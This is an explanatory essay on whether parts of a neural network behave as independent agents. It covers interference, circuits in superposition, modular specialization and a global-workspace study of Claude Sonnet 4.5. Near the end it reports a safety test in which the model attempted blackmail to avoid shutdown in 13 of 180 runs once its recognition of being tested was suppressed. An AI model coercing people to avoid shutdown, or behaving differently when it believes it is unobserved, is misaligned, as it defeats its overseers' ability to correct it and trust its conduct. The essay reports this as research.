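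Even with a shared goal, a part should rely less on a report that is full of noise. Suppose it reads a quantity f that varies around zero with variance V, and cross-talk adds unrelated noise with variance N. If the part multiplies the reading by a weight w, its average squared error is

(1 − w)²V + w²N

This is smallest when w = V/(V + N). If S = V/N is the ratio of signal power to interference power, the best weight is S/(S + 1).

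| S | Best weight | Share of the variance in f that stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

The values 82 and 10 come from the illustrative stream with 4,096 dimensions, when 50 and 400 features are active.

The weight affects behaviour when the part's own evidence conflicts with the report. Suppose that evidence favours some output with a strength of 1, while the true message from the rest of the network opposes it with a strength of 2. When the part adds its evidence to the weighted report, the total averages −0.98 at S = 82 and −0.82 at S = 10, so the message still outweighs the part's evidence. At S = 1 the average total is zero, so the part's evidence cancels a message twice as strong. In this example, cross-talk therefore has to be about as strong as the signal before the part looks independent.

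Nobody knows what S is in real models, but it probably varies widely between messages, because training can strengthen the important ones. Doubling the length of a message's vector quadruples S, and sending two copies with unrelated cross-talk doubles it, but both add interference for other readers. The formula also assumes a quantity that always varies, whereas for a feature that is usually absent, a neuron with a threshold does better than any fixed weight.

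A part that gives less weight to noisy signals from other parts is still serving the same objective as the rest of the network. If those signals became clearer, further training would raise the weight. Training also sets the weight for the usual level of noise, so it would stay the same on unusual text, where interference may be stronger. The part's output would then become more erratic, but the part would not become more independent.

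### Many small networks inside one

Interference might still favour separate parts by making it harder to run many computations at once. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, asked how many small networks, or circuits, can run inside a larger one when there aren't enough neurons to give each circuit its own. They made a mistake in calculating how errors pass through several layers, which Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025).

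Let the large network have N neurons in each layer and each circuit c neurons in each layer, and let at most z circuits be active on any input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of circuits that fit is about

T = N²/(z²c²)

A network with 16,384 neurons per layer can fit 1,024 circuits that each use 16 of them, if no circuits share neurons. With sharing, the formula gives about a million circuits if one is active at a time and about 10,000 if ten are. Doubling the number of active circuits cuts the total by a factor of four, so at 32 active circuits the total is back to 1,024 and sharing no longer helps. Pressure to store many skills therefore also favors keeping most of them inactive at any one time.

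In the construction, several neurons of the large network serve as copies of each circuit neuron, whose value is read by averaging over them. Any two circuits share at most one copy, so with ten copies, another circuit can distort the average by at most a tenth of its own activity.

The main error takes two layers to appear. Active circuits first leak into inactive ones, where the typical error is about √(zc/N). The leaked signals then return to the active circuits as noise. At layer l, from the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit is about

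√((l − 1)zTc²/N²)

In the example network, which has 4,000 circuits with ten active, the error in the active circuits is about 0.2 at the second layer and 0.4 at the fifth. The error in the inactive circuits stays near 0.1. The construction requires inactive circuits to suppress small disturbances, which a ReLU can do by returning zero. Without this suppression, the error would roughly double at every layer.

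These are plain MLPs with no residual stream, and the circuits do not use each other's results. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect the results to extend to networks with residual streams if the circuits are embedded differently. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test with hand-set weights, in which each circuit rotates a two-dimensional input. The framework worked when T(c/N)² was below 0.004. With that limit, the large network must be at least 250 times as wide as each circuit to fit more circuits than it could without sharing, which allows little superposition in a network small enough to run on a laptop.

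It is less clear whether training produces circuits like these. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons, since any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that small networks learned such sparse connections only when she added noise to the inputs. *Compressed Computation* notes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, but the toy network it examines has dense circuits.

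Language models seem to have switches for some of their computations. A comment on *Rotations in Superposition* points to features that detect whether a model recognizes a person or thing and control whether it looks up facts about them. In GPT-2 Small, a single neuron in the first layer detects this, while the lookup it controls is presumably much more complex. A network can also learn skills separately even when they share weights. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many models in a single set of parameters and trained each for thousands of steps without significantly disturbing the others.

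Shard theory describes shards as active only in certain contexts and as preferring certain outcomes. A circuit that switches on only in its own context has the first property but lacks the second. For example, a circuit that rotates a vector or looks up an athlete's sport has no preference about outcomes. Circuits would also be tied to contexts in a network with unlimited width and no crowding, because most knowledge is irrelevant to most texts, as chess openings are to a recipe.

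### How narrow a link has to be

Whether parts of a network specialize also depends on how much information they can exchange. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two modules of 100 neurons each. Each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. One bit in each direction was enough, because each module could recognize its own digit and send the other module only whether it was odd or even.

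The researchers varied the number of connections between the modules from one in each direction to all 10,000, and measured in three ways whether each module handled mainly its own digit. They tested how well a small readout could recover each digit from a module, and how much a module's activity changed when only the other digit changed. By both measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. They also looked for the weights most useful for recognizing each digit. By this measure, specialization began to rise with more connections present, but it did not increase much until they were reduced to about 11%.

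Even 100 connections can carry far more than one bit. The modules seem to have mixed their work whenever the connections between them had spare capacity, although they did not need to. If transformers behave similarly, slight noise in the messages between their parts would not keep those parts separate. The comparison is loose because the experiment removed connections, whereas interference adds noise to them.

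In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found the same sharp threshold in smaller modules. Modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then helped predict the other. When the modules communicated over many connections, specialization dropped immediately after their first exchange.

The researchers also gave both digits to both modules. The modules then specialized much less, and how much they did depended mainly on their size. They divided the work when each was too small to recognize both digits. The components of a transformer read from a common stream, which is more like this design than the one with separate digits. The division of work in a transformer may therefore depend more on limits to what a single component can compute than on limits to the channel.

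These were all small recurrent networks on simple tasks. The measures also describe only what information each module holds and what it does. But both modules learned from the same loss, and a module that handled only its own digit still contributed to the same answer.

### Why interference makes a poor wall

Interference carries traces of every active feature to components that have no use for them, whereas a summary keeps the details of a division's work from head office. In the construction by Linsefors and Bushnaq, the most damaging errors begin when active circuits disturb inactive ones. A part in such a network has less control over its own state than it would without superposition.

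Interference also affects communication within a part. A learned influence on behaviour would probably involve many heads and neurons in several layers, and these exchange information through the same residual stream as the rest of the network. They would communicate more freely with each other than with the rest of the network if they had their own reserved subspace, like the channels that Merullo and colleagues found between attention heads. Otherwise, noise strong enough to cut a part off from the rest would also disrupt the part itself.

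Training also adjusts every part of the network to reduce the same loss. A neuron in layer 3 may receive poor information about what other components are doing on a particular text, but training still corrects it for its effect on the prediction, including any harm it causes by interfering with them. Sharing a loss does not guarantee good coordination, because Williamson's control loss can occur even under shared objectives. But the training loss does penalize any part that makes the predictions worse, as long as the damage shows up on the training data.

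A part of a network would be closer to a separate agent if it had its own world-model, meaning private knowledge of how things are and what an action would lead to. One of shard theory's authors has guessed that even the most advanced shards will not have world-models that they can use in relative isolation from other shards, but admitted to having little evidence about advanced shards.

Another participant in the same discussion disagreed, citing bottlenecks in the brain. On one hypothesis about human decisions, memories relevant to a choice sit in physically separate networks and have to take turns reaching the neurons that weigh the evidence, because they share a limited number of "pipes". Each memory network could then count as a small world-model with its own recommendation. In a transformer, all the heads in a layer write to the residual stream together, so they don't have to take turns.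 If a transformer's shards have separate world-models, it would have to be because they read different things from the stream or store different knowledge in their weights.

### A workspace that many parts read

Global workspace theory describes the brain as a set of specialized processors that work mostly in isolation but share a small workspace whose contents all of them can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a similar structure in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. This paper is the report on proprietary models whose swapping experiments Shi and colleagues reviewed.

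For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the stream that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later in the text. They found these directions by averaging the effect of small changes in the stream over a thousand prompts. They then described the stream at each point as a combination of a few of these directions, plus a remainder. The J-space, named after the Jacobian matrices used to find it, is the part that the directions can describe.

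The J-space behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In these layers, a median of about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the stream. Several directions can stand for one idea, so the researchers also gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seemed to represent the category instead of remembering each item.

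To test whether many parts read the same contents, the researchers replaced one concept's direction with another's. In a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a larger test, they replaced countries, months, animals or number words in 16 kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present.

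In the workspace layers, the next MLP also amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, but gave no extra amplification to the directions in which single neurons write. Some attention heads specialize in copying J-space contents to later tokens. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that did this most strongly, the model's ability to report a concept they had inserted fell from 54% of trials to 9%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

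Important messages may also become clearer as they pass through the network. When the researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From the start of the workspace, the stream usually settled near one country or the other, so later components received a clear signal for one country, though it could be the wrong one.

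These results weaken the case that noise isolates parts of the network, since at least some contents reach many components in a form they can use. But much of the model's work does not depend on the workspace. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

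Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed length. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, although no count of characters appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, the count appeared there, and changing it changed the answer. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

Changing the count in the workspace does not affect the process that breaks lines, so in this sense the process is hard to overrule. Interference is probably not the reason, because the process has the count it needs and seems to read it along other directions. Its independence comes from what its weights respond to, and it would be just as independent in a stream without interference. It also shows no sign of having a goal of its own.

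Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found separate, enclosed modules outside the workspace. Their capacity figures depend on a method that covers only concepts corresponding to single tokens, so the method may miss part of the workspace. The explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model but does not test those figures.

### Clear messages and different aims

Even if the stream turned out to lose almost no information, the network could still contain parts with different aims. The managers who know everything and care only about their own divisions choose designs of 2 and 1, when 1.8 and 1.2 would be better for the company. Clearer reports can't improve these choices, because the reports are already accurate.

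Training on a single loss could leave a network in a similar position, since the loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples. Suppose training rewards encouragement in casual conversation and strict accuracy in mathematics. The network may learn one influence that favours encouragement in the first context and another that favours correction in the second. When a user proudly presents a proof that contains a mistake, the stream can supply both influences with the information that the user is proud and that the proof is wrong. They still push towards different replies, and the answer depends on which is stronger. If such cases are rare in training, the loss does little to reconcile the two.

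A safety test by Gurnee and colleagues shows why such conflicts are hard to identify. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the J-space directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

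A tendency towards blackmail may have been present all along, held back by another influence that depended on recognizing the test. But a single agent with consistent preferences might also behave differently once it stopped believing it was in a test. The experiment changed the information available to the model, so it can't distinguish a conflict between parts from a change of belief.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could find a part that promotes a particular outcome, give it a clean copy of everything the rest of the network represents, and test whether it still promotes that outcome. If the effect disappears, the part was acting on incomplete information. If the effect remains, the part may have its own criterion, or it may be unable to use the information. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers would have to check that the part responds to the same information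 in cases where nothing conflicts.
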